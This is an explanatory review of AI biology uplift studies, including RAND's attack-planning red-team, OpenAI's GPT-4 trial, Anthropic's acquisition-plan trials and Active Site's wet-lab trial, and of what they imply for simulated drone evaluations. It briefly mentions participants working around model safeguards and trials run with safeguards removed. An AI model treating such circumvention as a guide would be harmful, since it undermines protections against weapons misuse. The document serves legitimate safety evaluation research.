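# Stopping before the physical test: what biology uplift studies teach drone evaluations

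## What is an uplift study, and what does it mean to stop before the physical step?

Companies that build advanced AI models, and the governments that oversee them, test how much those models might help people who want to do harm. Biological weapons have long been among the main concerns, and in 2026 some evaluators began to look at drones as well. Causing harm with either takes physical work. Someone has to handle living material in a laboratory, or load software onto an aircraft and fly it. But many of the biology studies scored written plans and answers, and several of the drone evaluations ran entirely in a simulator. What can we conclude about real capability from a study that leaves out the physical work?

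A study most safely supports conclusions about what it scored. If a trial grades written plans, applying its results to laboratory work requires assuming that the quality of the plans tracks performance in the laboratory. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a proposed set of standards for such experiments, treats assumptions of this sort as a matter of construct validity, which is whether a measure captures the ability of interest or only a narrow proxy that is easy to score. A related concern is external validity, which is whether a result carries over to other people, tasks and settings. When a test stops before the physical step, both are harder to establish, and how much harder depends on what the test left out.

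### Uplift and how researchers measure it

Uplift is how much better people do at a task with an AI model than without it. An uplift study is an experiment that measures this difference, usually by dividing volunteers at random into two groups. The treatment group has the model, while the control group attempts the same task without it, usually with only the internet to help. The *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for the large AI developers, gives a biological example in which both groups attempt steps of a laboratory protocol, one with an AI model and one with web search. The difference between their results indicates the risk that the model adds. Much worrying information is already public, and a model that merely repeats it adds little for someone who can use a search engine.

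Researchers can report the difference in two ways, which are both correct but leave rather different impressions. If 8 of every 100 people succeed in the control group and 12 of every 100 succeed with AI, the uplift is four percentage points, or a 1.5-fold increase.

Organisations define "uplift" differently. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, the research organisation RAND applies the term to any gain in human performance from AI access, while the UK's AI institute ties it to harmful tasks and bad actors. OpenAI seldom uses the term, but has used it to mean the improvement from one model version to the next. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) call "human uplift study" a misnomer because such a study may find no improvement.

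They interviewed 16 people who had run or were running these experiments, and the control group came up as a central difficulty. Some studies allow only basic internet search, while others offer human experts or rival software, and each choice changes what the uplift figure means. An internet-only control has become hard to arrange. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, warns that search engines now build AI into their results and that participants can consult a commercial chatbot at home. Either kind of access gives the control group some of the treatment, which tends to shrink the measured difference.

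Many of these studies recruit novices, people with little or no training in the task, because the concern is that AI could enable attacks by people who could not have managed alone. Researchers cannot recruit actual attackers, so Paskov and colleagues describe them using students or professionals whose motives and constraints differ from an adversary's. Results also depend on participants' skill with AI. One of the paper's interviewees expected a person who had never used a chatbot to gain very little from one, but to do better after six months' practice, so a result from novices goes out of date even if the model stays the same.

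A model-alone evaluation tests what the AI system achieves without volunteers. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends running three conditions on the same task: people alone, AI alone, and people with AI. Comparing people with and without AI gives the uplift. The AI-alone condition shows whether the human contributed anything or the model had already produced a nearly complete solution. *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) describes something close to this design on real hardware. Two teams of Anthropic employees who were not robotics experts worked with an off-the-shelf robot dog, one team with Anthropic's Claude model and the other with only the internet. The researchers checked beforehand whether the model could do the job unaided.

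A study can leave out the people, the physical work, or both. An uplift study of written plans has human participants but no laboratory work. The simulated drone tests in Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) have neither human participants nor real aircraft. A reader who wants to infer from these tests what a person with AI could do in the world has to account for both omissions, and it is easy to notice only one.

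### What the physical step involves

The physical step is the part of a task that somebody does with real materials or hardware. In biology it happens in a wet lab, a laboratory where people handle real biological materials. Much of this work depends on tacit knowledge, which is practical skill that people gain by doing and that written instructions do not fully convey. Evaluators can ask about it on paper, for instance by describing a failed experiment and asking what went wrong. The Frontier Model Forum lists such troubleshooting as something question-based tests may cover. A correct written diagnosis does not show whether the person at the bench would have noticed the problem, described it properly to the model, and had the manual skill to fix it.

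A rough sum shows why this matters. Suppose a task succeeds only when the plan is workable and the person then manages to carry it out:

chance of success = chance of a workable plan × chance of carrying out a workable plan

A study that scores plans measures the first factor alone. Take some invented figures. AI raises the chance of a workable plan from 20% to 40%, and novices carry out a workable plan one time in ten, with or without AI. The gain is 20 percentage points on paper and only two at the bench, where success goes from 2% to 4%. Now let the model help at the bench as well, by talking the novice through mistakes, so that the second factor rises from 10% to 30%. Success goes from 2% to 12%, a sixfold increase where the written study found a doubling. The written study overstates the gain in percentage points in both cases, and in the second it understates the ratio. (The sum ignores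 the skilled person who rescues a bad plan, which is one reason to be careful about applying it to experts.)

To measure both factors without creating a hazard, researchers use a surrogate task, a harmless task that needs much the same skills as the dangerous one. The research group Active Site used one in its trial with 153 novices, as did a smaller pilot, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025). Choosing a surrogate is difficult because the experiment cannot detect uplift if the control group can already do the task. The pilot's researchers recommend starting from an explicit description of the feared attacker, rather than searching for an ideal protocol, and then adding obstacles that a person without AI would struggle to overcome, such as a tight time limit. They also want a record of how participants used the model to carry the same weight as the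 numerical results.

### Two sequences of evidence

Both fields have a ladder of tests that runs from isolated skills towards the real task. The rungs do not match exactly.

| How far the test goes | Biology | Drones |
|---|---|---|
| Separate pieces of knowledge or skill | Knowledge questions | Coding tasks |
| A complete piece of work, nothing physical | Written plans | Simulation |
| Real equipment, simulated surroundings | No close equivalent | Hardware-in-the-loop test |
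| Real materials or hardware, controlled setting | Surrogate task in a wet lab | Flight test |
| Conditions close to actual use | None: the real task is itself the danger | Field trial |

Knowledge questions take few resources to run, and evaluators can reuse the same set for every new model. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, describes two private sets, one in chemistry and one in biology, each with more than 280 open-ended questions and a comparison score from specialists, mostly PhD holders. These sets test whether a model has the relevant information. Written plans also test whether it can put that information in order and leave nothing out. The institute scores laboratory protocols for feasibility on a ten-point scale, where a score below five means that at least one essential component is missing. It then had selected protocols tried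 in a wet lab to check whether the scores were meaningful. The lab work tests the protocol itself, and evaluators would need a surrogate task with novices to find out whether a novice could follow it.

For drones, the engineer Josh Holder built DroneBench, a set of coding tasks that he describes in *drone bench*. It is separate from Drone-Bench, a benchmark from the AI evaluation company Andon Labs. One DroneBench task tests whether a model can write the software that keeps an aircraft under control. Engineers can run such software as a whole in simulation, which lets them repeat a scenario exactly, vary the weather at will, and crash the simulated aircraft any number of times (Jiang, Deng and colleagues, 2025, *A Step-by-Step Guide to Creating a Robust Autonomous Drone Testing Pipeline*).

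A hardware-in-the-loop test runs the software on the real flight computer while a simulator supplies the sensor readings. Jiang and colleagues value it because it includes communication delays and sensor noise, and tests whether the computer responds fast enough. Teams use the term slightly differently. In *Validating Terrain Models in Digital Twins for Trustworthy sUAS Operations* (2025), a study of small drones, the ground-control equipment is also real.

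Then comes a flight test, which adds the actual dynamics of flight. It takes place somewhere controlled, often indoors behind nets or on a tether. One arena that Jiang and colleagues cite measures seven metres by seven by four and has 16 cameras tracking the aircraft. A field trial adds wind, obstacles and bystanders, which the engineers don't control. Terrain can matter too. The small-drone team chose a Michigan farm with one nearly flat area and one gully at least six metres deep.

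These later stages are all ordinary in drone engineering. Jiang and colleagues complain that many commercial developers skip simulation and go straight to real-world flying because they lack time or equipment. AI evaluators who stop at the simulator are leaving out the part that drone companies are most likely to do.

### Why developers want this evidence

Developers use evaluations to decide whether to release a model and what safeguards to put around it. Many have published safety frameworks that commit them to testing for dangerous biological capabilities, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*. Paskov and colleagues note that the EU AI Act now mandates evaluations of the most advanced models, and that state laws in New York and California require public reporting of safety evaluations.

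A developer that underestimates a model may release it with too little protection, and one that overestimates it may block chemists and biologists from getting answers to ordinary questions. When models scored below experts on biology benchmarks, a poor score could help rule out the danger, and there was little need for laboratory tests. Once models outscore experts, benchmarks can't show how much a model would help novices, because a high score is compatible with a large effect or almost none. A researcher who worked on the Active Site trial makes this point in a post for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and adds that companies typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, while a rigorous trial can take many weeks. Evaluators therefore have a reason to prefer tests that stop before the physical step. Still, the industry seems to want physical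 evidence. The Frontier Model Forum's *Grant-Making to Address AI-Bio Risk Challenges* announces that the Forum and the non-profit Sentinel Bio are funding a large wet-lab study of uplift to non-experts.

### An argument by analogy

Using biology trials to interpret drone evaluations is an argument by analogy. Biology has had longer to compare results on paper with results in the lab, but its trials were not designed to test anything about drones. A disappointing lab result would not by itself show that simulated flights are misleading. The strength of the argument depends on three similarities between the fields.

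The comparison between biology and drone studies depends on their leaving out similar steps. A written biology study leaves out hands-on lab work and the behaviour of living material. A simulated flight leaves out the aircraft and, in a model-alone test, whoever would build and adjust it. But graders don't carry out a written protocol, whereas a simulator runs the code, and the same code may later fly an aircraft. *ROSflight 2.0* (2025) describes an autopilot system whose software can move from the simulator to the aircraft unchanged, though it notes that in many cases the move to hardware requires extensive modifications. If simulation already exposes most of what would go wrong in the air, biology studies are a much weaker precedent for drone evaluations.

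The comparison also depends on evaluators in both fields skipping the physical step for similar reasons. Both face cost, delay and safety concerns. But biologists cannot ethically attempt the dangerous task, so they depend on surrogates however much money they have. Drone researchers can fly a harmless version of nearly the same task. In Anthropic's *Project Pilot*, for example, the aircraft had to find and follow a person around an office. If drone researchers stop at the simulator mainly for convenience, biology's experience is a weaker justification, and its workarounds may not be the right ones to copy.

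Finally, the lesson carries over only if the errors are in the same direction. If written scores overstate what novices do in a laboratory, simulated scores must also overstate what happens in flight. They might, since a simulator omits faults that its designers did not think of. But they might instead understate it, because a model working alone has no human partner to spot a bad sensor or look up a fix. Physical trials with people may also underestimate a model, according to the METR post, when its users are still learning to use it well.

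## What did biology studies learn by scoring written work?

In January 2024, RAND and OpenAI each published an early attempt to measure uplift by scoring written work. RAND gave teams seven weeks to plan a biological attack, and OpenAI gave individuals up to five hours to answer questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. Neither found that AI made a statistically significant difference. In 2025 Anthropic reported a large benefit from AI on a similar planning exercise, and in 2026 another group reported that novices with AI beat novices without it on seven of eight sets of biology tasks. Better models probably explain some of the change, but the studies also differed in who took part, whether the model refused dangerous questions, and how graders awarded points.

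### RAND's attack-planning exercise

In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) ran a red-team exercise, in which researchers play attackers. They wrote four scenarios, each with a fictional group, its aims and its resources, and gave each scenario to three teams of three people. One team had only the internet, and the other two each also had a large language model (LLM, the kind of AI system behind chatbots). The models dated from summer 2023, and RAND identified them only as LLM A and LLM B. Team members could each spend up to 80 hours on a written plan. RAND wanted every team to include a strategist, someone with biology experience and someone used to working with LLMs, so the teams weren't complete novices.

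Eight specialists scored the plans from 1, for a plan with catastrophic flaws, to 9, for a flawless one. Four of them judged the biology and four the operation. They scored alone at first, then met for two days. Whoever had given a plan its lowest score explained why, followed by whoever had given the highest, and everyone then submitted a final score. Mouton and colleagues combined the two halves with a geometric mean:

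viability = √(biological feasibility × operational feasibility)

This method lowers a lopsided plan's score more than an ordinary average would. One team with LLM A scored 4.50 for its operation but only 1.25 for its biology, which was wrong in some places and vague in the rest. Its viability score was 2.37, whereas an ordinary average would have been 2.88.

The internet-only teams averaged 3.52 and the teams with an LLM averaged 3.30. If the models made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least this large about 64% of the time (p = 0.64). No plan reached the "satisfactory" part of the scale, which starts at 7.

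This is weak evidence that the models were useless. With 12 teams, the researchers could have detected only a difference of about one point or more, and they estimated that detecting a gap of 0.22 would take ten times as many teams. The exercise also tested the models with their safeguards on, so the result might not hold for someone who had removed them. Teams with LLM A complained that it refused detailed questions, and went back to Google. LLM B answered more readily, but its users spent time checking its answers.

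The make-up of a team seems to have mattered more than its access to AI. RAND gave one scenario to three extra teams, all with an LLM. Two had little experience of biology or LLMs and scored 2.12 and 1.25. The third was skilled at getting round safeguards and scored 5.24, the highest of all 15 teams, although the chat logs suggested that the score came from careful reading of published papers. That score may be generous, because only four specialists graded the plan and it did not go through the group discussion that lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. The teams that scored 1.25 and 5.24 used the same model. In a trial with only a handful of people in each group, differences this large between people can easily look like an effect of AI.

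### OpenAI's trial with experts and students

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) tested 100 people working alone. Half were biologists with PhDs and laboratory experience, and half were students who had taken at least one university biology course. In each group, 25 people chosen at random could use only the internet, and the other 25 could also use GPT-4. Everyone attempted five tasks, one for each stage from the initial idea to release. The tasks concerned different agents and processes, so nobody could put the answers together into a complete method.

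On a ten-point scale, accuracy was 0.88 points higher with GPT-4 among the experts and 0.25 points higher among the students. Completeness was 0.82 points higher among the experts and 0.41 among the students. GPT-4 did not save either group time. The trial can't separate the effect of expertise from the effect of refusals, because the experts had a research version that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students had the ordinary version and spent some of their time trying to get past its safeguards.

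None of the differences was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. The more measures a study tests, the more likely it is that one will look impressive by chance, so the correction requires stronger evidence for each. The researchers note that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if they had tested only that. OpenAI also argued that conventional statistics suit this purpose poorly because they are designed mainly to avoid false alarms, whereas in a safety test a missed danger may do far more harm. It settled on "at most a mild uplift", which seems fair for a weak positive result from a trial that could detect only very large effects.

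OpenAI suggested several reasons its conclusion differed from RAND's, including that its study used an unrestricted model and a larger sample, and tested individuals for hours instead of teams for weeks. Both groups cautioned that they had tested planning or access to information, not laboratory work. Mouton and colleagues cited the computer scientist Andrew Ng's point that planning how to win an Olympic medal is very different from winning one.

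### Anthropic's acquisition plans

For Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, Anthropic ran a trial in which people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other participants also had Claude with its safeguards removed. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), each group had 8 to 10 participants, who were recruited through the contractors Sepal AI and Mercor, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans.

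Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports that participants with Claude 4 models, especially Opus 4, scored much higher than the control group. Their plans still had some critical failures, mistakes serious enough to make a plan fail, but substantially fewer than the control group's. The trade publication The Stack, in *Claude 4 of blackmail bioweapons and bad code*, quotes Anthropic's conclusion that both of its new models made "critical errors that would have prevented real-world success for many actors".

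Anthropic presented the trial as an update to RAND's finding because models had improved a good deal since 2023. But only RAND's teams had to work around safeguards, and RAND graded a whole attack, while Anthropic graded only the acquisition of a weapon. Some of the apparent progress could come from removing the safeguards, and repeating RAND's scenarios with a newer, unrestricted model would help show how much. The groups were also small enough for one or two unusually able participants to shift the average.

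Anthropic has since run trials with newer models. *Section 2*, a third-party summary of part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, gives results for a virology trial. Participants with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.6 for Claude Opus 4.5. Nobody produced a complete protocol. Opus 4.6 users may have had more critical failures than users of the older Opus 4.5 because the model was less helpful on this task, or the participants may have differed. We can't tell which from the averages alone. In a separate trial on catastrophic scenarios, graders judged no plan to be both highly uplifted and likely to succeed.

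A plan's score can improve a great deal without the plan becoming usable. Going from 6.6 critical failures to 4.3 improves the document, but both plans fail if any one critical failure is enough to stop the work.

### Novices on eight sets of tasks

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave participants something closer to an exam in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. "In silico" means done on a computer, and "dual-use" describes knowledge that can be used for both legitimate research and harm. Five of the eight task sets asked participants to choose correct answers, one asked for short written responses, and two involved longer coding problems. Several of the sets covered practical matters such as troubleshooting virology experiments, but participants only had to give the answer.

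The study had 57 novices. Ten came from fields such as English, philosophy and political science and answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months. They alternated between having AI and not having it, so each person's work with AI could be compared with their work without it. The other 47 had a scientific or technical background and could program in Python. They worked on the coding problems, usually one each, and had AI either throughout or not at all. Participants had up to 13 hours for the most involved tasks. Those with AI could use several models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, once it came out, Claude Opus 4, and could check one model's answers against another's. Those without AI could search the web but had to avoid AI-written search summaries.

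Participants with AI scored higher on seven of the eight sets. The table gives some of the average scores, where 1 is perfect.

| Task | Novices without AI | Novices with AI | Experts without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 0.051 | 0.277 | 0.222 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 0.104 | 0.413 | 0.310 |
| One coding task from the Agentic Bio-Capabilities Benchmark | 0.167 | 0.778 | No comparison |
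| Long-Form Virology | 0.582 | 0.534 | No comparison |

Overall, AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, so novices with AI were right about three and a half times as often. The paper's abstract calls them 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is an odds ratio. Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. At 5% accuracy they are 5 to 95, or about 0.053, and multiplying by 4.16 gives 0.219, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 18%. The effect is large, and even the low end of the 95% confidence interval, an odds ratio of 2.63, would be a substantial gain.

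They were also still wrong more than four times in five, partly because many questions require the participant to pick out every true statement from a list of four to ten, with no partial credit in the main score. Someone who tossed a coin for each of ten statements would get the whole question right about once in a thousand tries.

Experts had taken four of the task sets, and novices with AI outscored them on three. On the fourth, the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, the experts scored 0.325 and the novices 0.253. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could not use AI or consult colleagues. Outscoring them under those conditions shows that a novice with AI can answer hard questions in a specialist's field, but not that the novice could do the specialist's job.

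AI made no clear difference on Long-Form Virology, a design problem for which every participant received the key scientific paper. Zhang and colleagues suspect that AI had less to add because participants had to read the right source but not search for it. They also accidentally omitted a required part of the instructions, and some models refused to help, so the result is hard to interpret. If their explanation is right, AI may help on other tasks partly by finding the right material, and the gap between the AI group and a control group that already had that material would be smaller.

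The models often scored higher alone than novices did using AI. On LAB-Bench, a set of questions about biology research, the best model alone scored 0.605 and novices with AI scored 0.422. On the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, the scores were 0.492 and 0.253. The novices were evidently failing to get the best from the models or overruling correct answers. The main exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, where novices with AI scored 0.278 and the best model alone scored 0.211. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that human involvement helps on more open-ended problems. However, that result is hard to rely on because a few participants had found questions from the set posted in full online, which led the researchers to stop collecting data on it early.

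Two further limits affect how far the results generalise. The scores on the written and multiple-choice sets come from ten people, however many questions each answered. Some participants also had experience testing language models or writing prompts, so they were novices in biology but not necessarily in using AI.

The paper's abstract and main text describe its safeguards result differently. According to the abstract, 89.6% of participants with AI reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information. According to the main text, 89.6% gave no indication of difficulty in what they wrote, so the figure would include anyone who ran into a refusal and didn't mention it.

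### How a document becomes a score

RAND's specialists judged each plan as a whole, while OpenAI used rubrics, which list what a good answer contains and assign points to each item. Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity firm, wrote a rubric for each task by working back from an ideal answer. A virologist then scored every response without knowing whether its writer had used GPT-4, a second expert confirmed the score, and an AI grader checked it again. The accuracy score measured whether the response included the key steps, and the completeness score measured whether it included the details needed to perform them.

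In OpenAI's accuracy score, anyone who missed an early step got no points for the more advanced steps in that part of the task, since in practice the work would have stopped there. A simple tally would give 90% to a plan with nine good steps out of ten, even if the missing one made the rest pointless. Anthropic deals with this problem differently, by counting critical failures separately.

Even a careful grader can reward the writing instead of the knowledge behind it. Responses written with GPT-4 tended to be longer and include more relevant details, but OpenAI's researchers point out that people using the internet may have found the same details without recording them. Hiding who used AI doesn't solve this, because graders still see the difference in length. Two years later, Zhang and colleagues found that answers written with AI were about 38 words longer on average and more often set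 out as step-by-step lists, but slightly less clear.

Other errors don't show up in the written work. A rubric covers only the mistakes its author thought of. Anthropic gives the examples of subtle visual cues that an experienced scientist uses to judge when a reaction is ready, and parts of a protocol that nobody writes down. A plan can omit these and still look complete to an expert, who may fill the gap without noticing. A grader also cannot tell whether the writer understood the plan or copied it from the model.

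Novices are poor judges of what a model tells them. In Zhang and colleagues' study, when participants with AI said they were 100% confident, they were right only about 45% of the time, compared with about 35% for those without AI. A confident mistake that would lose a mark in an exam could waste weeks in a laboratory, where there is no answer key to reveal it.

Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 by itself on creative biology questions. The model averaged 0.45, but its score rose to 0.81 when the testers counted only the best of 30 attempts at each question. Anthropic treated the average as the more realistic measure because an attacker, unlike the testers, would have no way to score the 30 answers and tell which was correct.

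Written grading can also be too harsh because it allows only one attempt. Someone doing the work can see that a step has failed, ask the model why, and try again, so a mistake that loses points on paper may delay them by only a few days.

### From a sound plan to a successful one

These hidden errors, and the chance to correct mistakes along the way, all bear on whether someone can carry out a plan that graders have approved. They act on the second factor in the earlier calculation, which can be written as:

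P(success) = P(sound plan) × P(execution given that plan)

P stands for probability, and a sound plan here means one that graders would pass. The words "given that plan" are important because a plan written with AI and one written without it may both pass, yet differ in how likely a novice is to make them work.

In the two cases already worked through, AI either left execution unchanged or improved it. Hidden errors add a third case. In a new invented example, AI raises the share of plans that pass from 25% to 50%. Without AI, novices successfully carry out 6% of the plans that pass, about the rate expected for a task with ten consecutive steps that each work three times in four. Their overall chance of success without AI is 25% × 6%, or 1.5%. With AI, their chance depends on how AI affects execution.

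| Effect of AI on execution | Sound plans | Execution | Success with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | 50% | 6% | 3% |
| The model also helps during the work | 50% | 12% | 6% |
| The plans contain errors that graders can't see | 50% | 3% | 1.5% |

A written study would report that AI doubled the share of sound plans whether AI had actually doubled the chance of success, quadrupled it or left it unchanged.

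Anthropic argues that a model, unlike a website, can help in real time when someone gets stuck, which would raise the execution figure. The overconfidence that Zhang and colleagues measured could lower it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), the paper on Active Site's laboratory trial, notes that benchmarks don't show whether novices can draw out a model's expertise or apply its answers over a long, complex task. Zhang and colleagues go beyond their evidence when they suggest that models may be lowering the barrier of tacit knowledge. Their participants did no laboratory work, and the researchers themselves call the step from digital tasks to the laboratory an urgent open question.

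The formula also shows why a negative result for written plans doesn't rule out uplift. RAND's teams wrote no better plans with AI, but a model might still help someone carry out a plan. If the success rate for plans stayed at 25% and the rate for execution rose from 6% to 12%, overall success would double, but a study of written plans would find no effect. The research organisation Epoch AI, in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, concludes that existing evaluations show AI-enabled biological risks are plausible but don't give strong evidence that amateurs could develop a weapon. It expects that physical uplift studies will probably be needed to resolve the doubts.

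All of this assumes that the novice who writes the plan also carries it out. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026) briefly compares Zhang and colleagues' study with the Active Site trial, which found no significant gain in completing the full laboratory workflow. It raises the possibility that a novice could design an experiment with AI and have trained staff or an automated "cloud laboratory" perform it. If execution then succeeded 60% of the time with or without AI, overall success in the example above would rise from 15% to 30%. Success also doubles when novices do the work themselves, but here the gain is 15 percentage points instead of 1.5. Written scores would then be a much better guide to risk, though not a perfect one, since a skilled technician might notice an error that both the novice and the grader had missed.

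## What happened when people were tested in a real laboratory?

In the summer of 2025, Active Site tested the laboratory work that written studies leave out. It gave 153 novices access to a laboratory for eight weeks and gave half of them AI. AI made no detectable difference on the trial's main measure, with 5.2% of the people with AI succeeding, against 6.6% of those without. But so few people succeeded in either group that the trial could easily have missed a doubling of the success rate. Most of the finer measures modestly favoured the group with AI.

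### How the trial worked

Active Site recruited people around Boston who had no more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Four in five were undergraduates, and half studied a biological subject. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Everyone worked without human guidance in 39 four-hour sessions.

The AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous requests) were switched off, so refusals were much less of a problem than in RAND's exercise. Firewalls blocked the internet group from chatbots and AI search summaries, and only four of its members later reported occasional AI use. All participants took a four-hour course on using AI before they learned which group they were in.

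The three core tasks, out of five, were keeping human cells alive over several generations (cell culture), joining pieces of DNA into a specified sequence (molecular cloning), and producing a harmless virus. Together they represented the main stages of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The other two were a warm-up in measuring tiny volumes of liquid and an exercise in measuring RNA. The researchers chose harmless and unrelated materials so that the tasks together would not produce anything dangerous.

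Participants received a goal for each task but no protocol, and they had to pick their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. They could make as many attempts as they liked. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them. The researchers publicly registered the main outcome, completion of all three core tasks, before the trial began. This matters because some of the other outcomes look better for AI.

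### What the participants achieved

Four people with AI and five without it completed the core tasks, a difference that chance could easily produce (P = 0.759). The table shows the actual success rates beside those the researchers assumed when deciding how many people to recruit. The actual rates for individual tasks come from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by the trial team.

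| Task | Without AI, assumed | Without AI, actual | With AI, assumed | With AI, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 53% | 55% | 58% | 69% |
| Molecular cloning | 58.5% | 18% | 85.5% | 16% |
| Virus production | 42% | 12% | 63% | 18% |
| All three | 18.8% | 6.6% | 40.4% | 5.2% |

AI showed the clearest sign of a benefit in cell culture and helped least with cloning, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. The difference in cell culture fell just short of statistical significance (P = 0.059), but it was significant among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, where 80% succeeded with AI and 62.5% without it (P = 0.025). That second comparison deserves some caution because it leaves out people who dropped out, and the researchers did not correct for testing several tasks. The AI group also finished cell culture about six days sooner on average.

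The researchers afterwards combined all five tasks in one statistical model, which assumes that AI's effects on the tasks are related and allows for differences in participants' ability. They estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a "typical" task of this kind by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). For the three core tasks together, the estimate is 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35), whereas the raw count gives 0.79 because fewer people succeeded with AI than without. The model shows a small gain instead of a small deficit because it also uses results from the tasks on which the AI group did better. That seems a sensible way to use thin data, but both intervals include no effect, and the estimated probability of any benefit on a typical task is about 86%.

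Participants with AI also tended to get further before they failed. The researchers split four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the completion rate was higher in the AI group for 21 of them. (Active Site's summary gives 16 of 17, which is the count without the RNA task.) This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has passed the four before it, so the same few people can put their group ahead at every step. In a separate model of how far people progressed, the probability that AI helped was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

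### What forecasters had expected

Most people who predicted the result expected AI to do better. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people before the results came out: 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The table gives the median predictions for the share of novices who would complete the core tasks. The biosecurity experts' predictions fell between those of the other two groups.

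| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Although the virologists know this work best, their forecasts were the least accurate, mainly because they overestimated how well novices would do without AI. They expected nearly a third to succeed, perhaps because people who have done a procedure for years forget how hard it was to learn. They predicted that AI would raise the success rate by only a third, a smaller proportional gain than the superforecasters expected. That prediction matches the trial's modelled estimate of a 1.32-fold increase, but the comparison is rough because the virologists' figure is one median divided by another and only 17 of them took part.

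Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters how likely people were to cause a major disease outbreak in 2028, meaning one with at least 100,000 deaths or a trillion dollars in damage. Of the 65 who answered again after seeing the results, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, a modest change for a group that had expected five times as many successes with AI as there were. But the question covered laboratory accidents as well as attacks, and a trial of novices has little bearing on how often professionals have accidents.

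### What the result cannot exclude

A trial that finds no significant difference is informative only if it would probably have detected a difference large enough to matter. A trial's power is its chance of detecting such a difference. The researchers had planned for 90% power, assuming that nearly a fifth of the internet group would succeed. Only five people in that group did, so the trial lost most of that power.

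With five successes in the internet group, the AI group would have needed about 13 for the difference to be significant on the researchers' test. If AI truly doubled the success rate, we would expect about ten, which would not have been significant. The researchers calculated that the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would raise success from 6.6% to about 12%, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling, which would raise it to about 17.5%.

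The usual formula for comparing two proportions shows how large a trial would need to be:

people per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the success rate without AI and p₂ is the rate with it. The 1.96 sets the usual 5% threshold for a false alarm, and the 0.84 sets the power at 80%. Detecting a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2% would take about 317 people per group, roughly four times as many as the actual trial had. The researchers used a one-sided test, which looks only for a benefit from AI and needs fewer people, but it would still need about 250 per group.

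The trial's 95% interval for the difference between the groups runs from 9.9 percentage points worse with AI to 6.9 points better. That rules out the 15-point gain implied by the forecasters' medians and the 22-point gain that the researchers had planned for. The interval for the ratio between the groups doesn't rule out the same expectations. The forecasters' figures imply that AI would multiply the success rate by 2.25 and the planning figures imply 2.15, both below the interval's upper limit of 2.62.

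The percentage points are the better guide to how many novices could now do this work, and they are reassuring for mid-2025 models. The ratio is more useful for judging how far AI multiplies an existing risk, which the trial leaves fairly open. *BioTIER* (2026), which introduces a test of whether models refuse dangerous biological requests, notes that widespread failure in both groups reduced the trial's statistical power. It still identifies an important gap between models' benchmark scores and what people manage in a laboratory.

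### Why AI helped less at the bench than on paper

Zhang and colleagues' novices were about three and a half times as likely to be right when they had AI. For a typical laboratory task, even the top of the interval was lower, at 2.62. Part of the difference arises because success can't triple on a task that 55% of people complete without help. But unaided success rates in cloning and virus production were low enough to triple, and the gain with AI was still well below threefold in both.

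The obvious explanation is that novices lack tacit knowledge. A novice may read a good description of healthy cells and still not recognise them under a microscope. Both groups in the trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, and the researchers suggest that watching someone work may teach these skills better than text. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, the paper on the smaller pilot at Los Alamos, also argues that for untrained people, skill is often a bigger barrier than knowledge.

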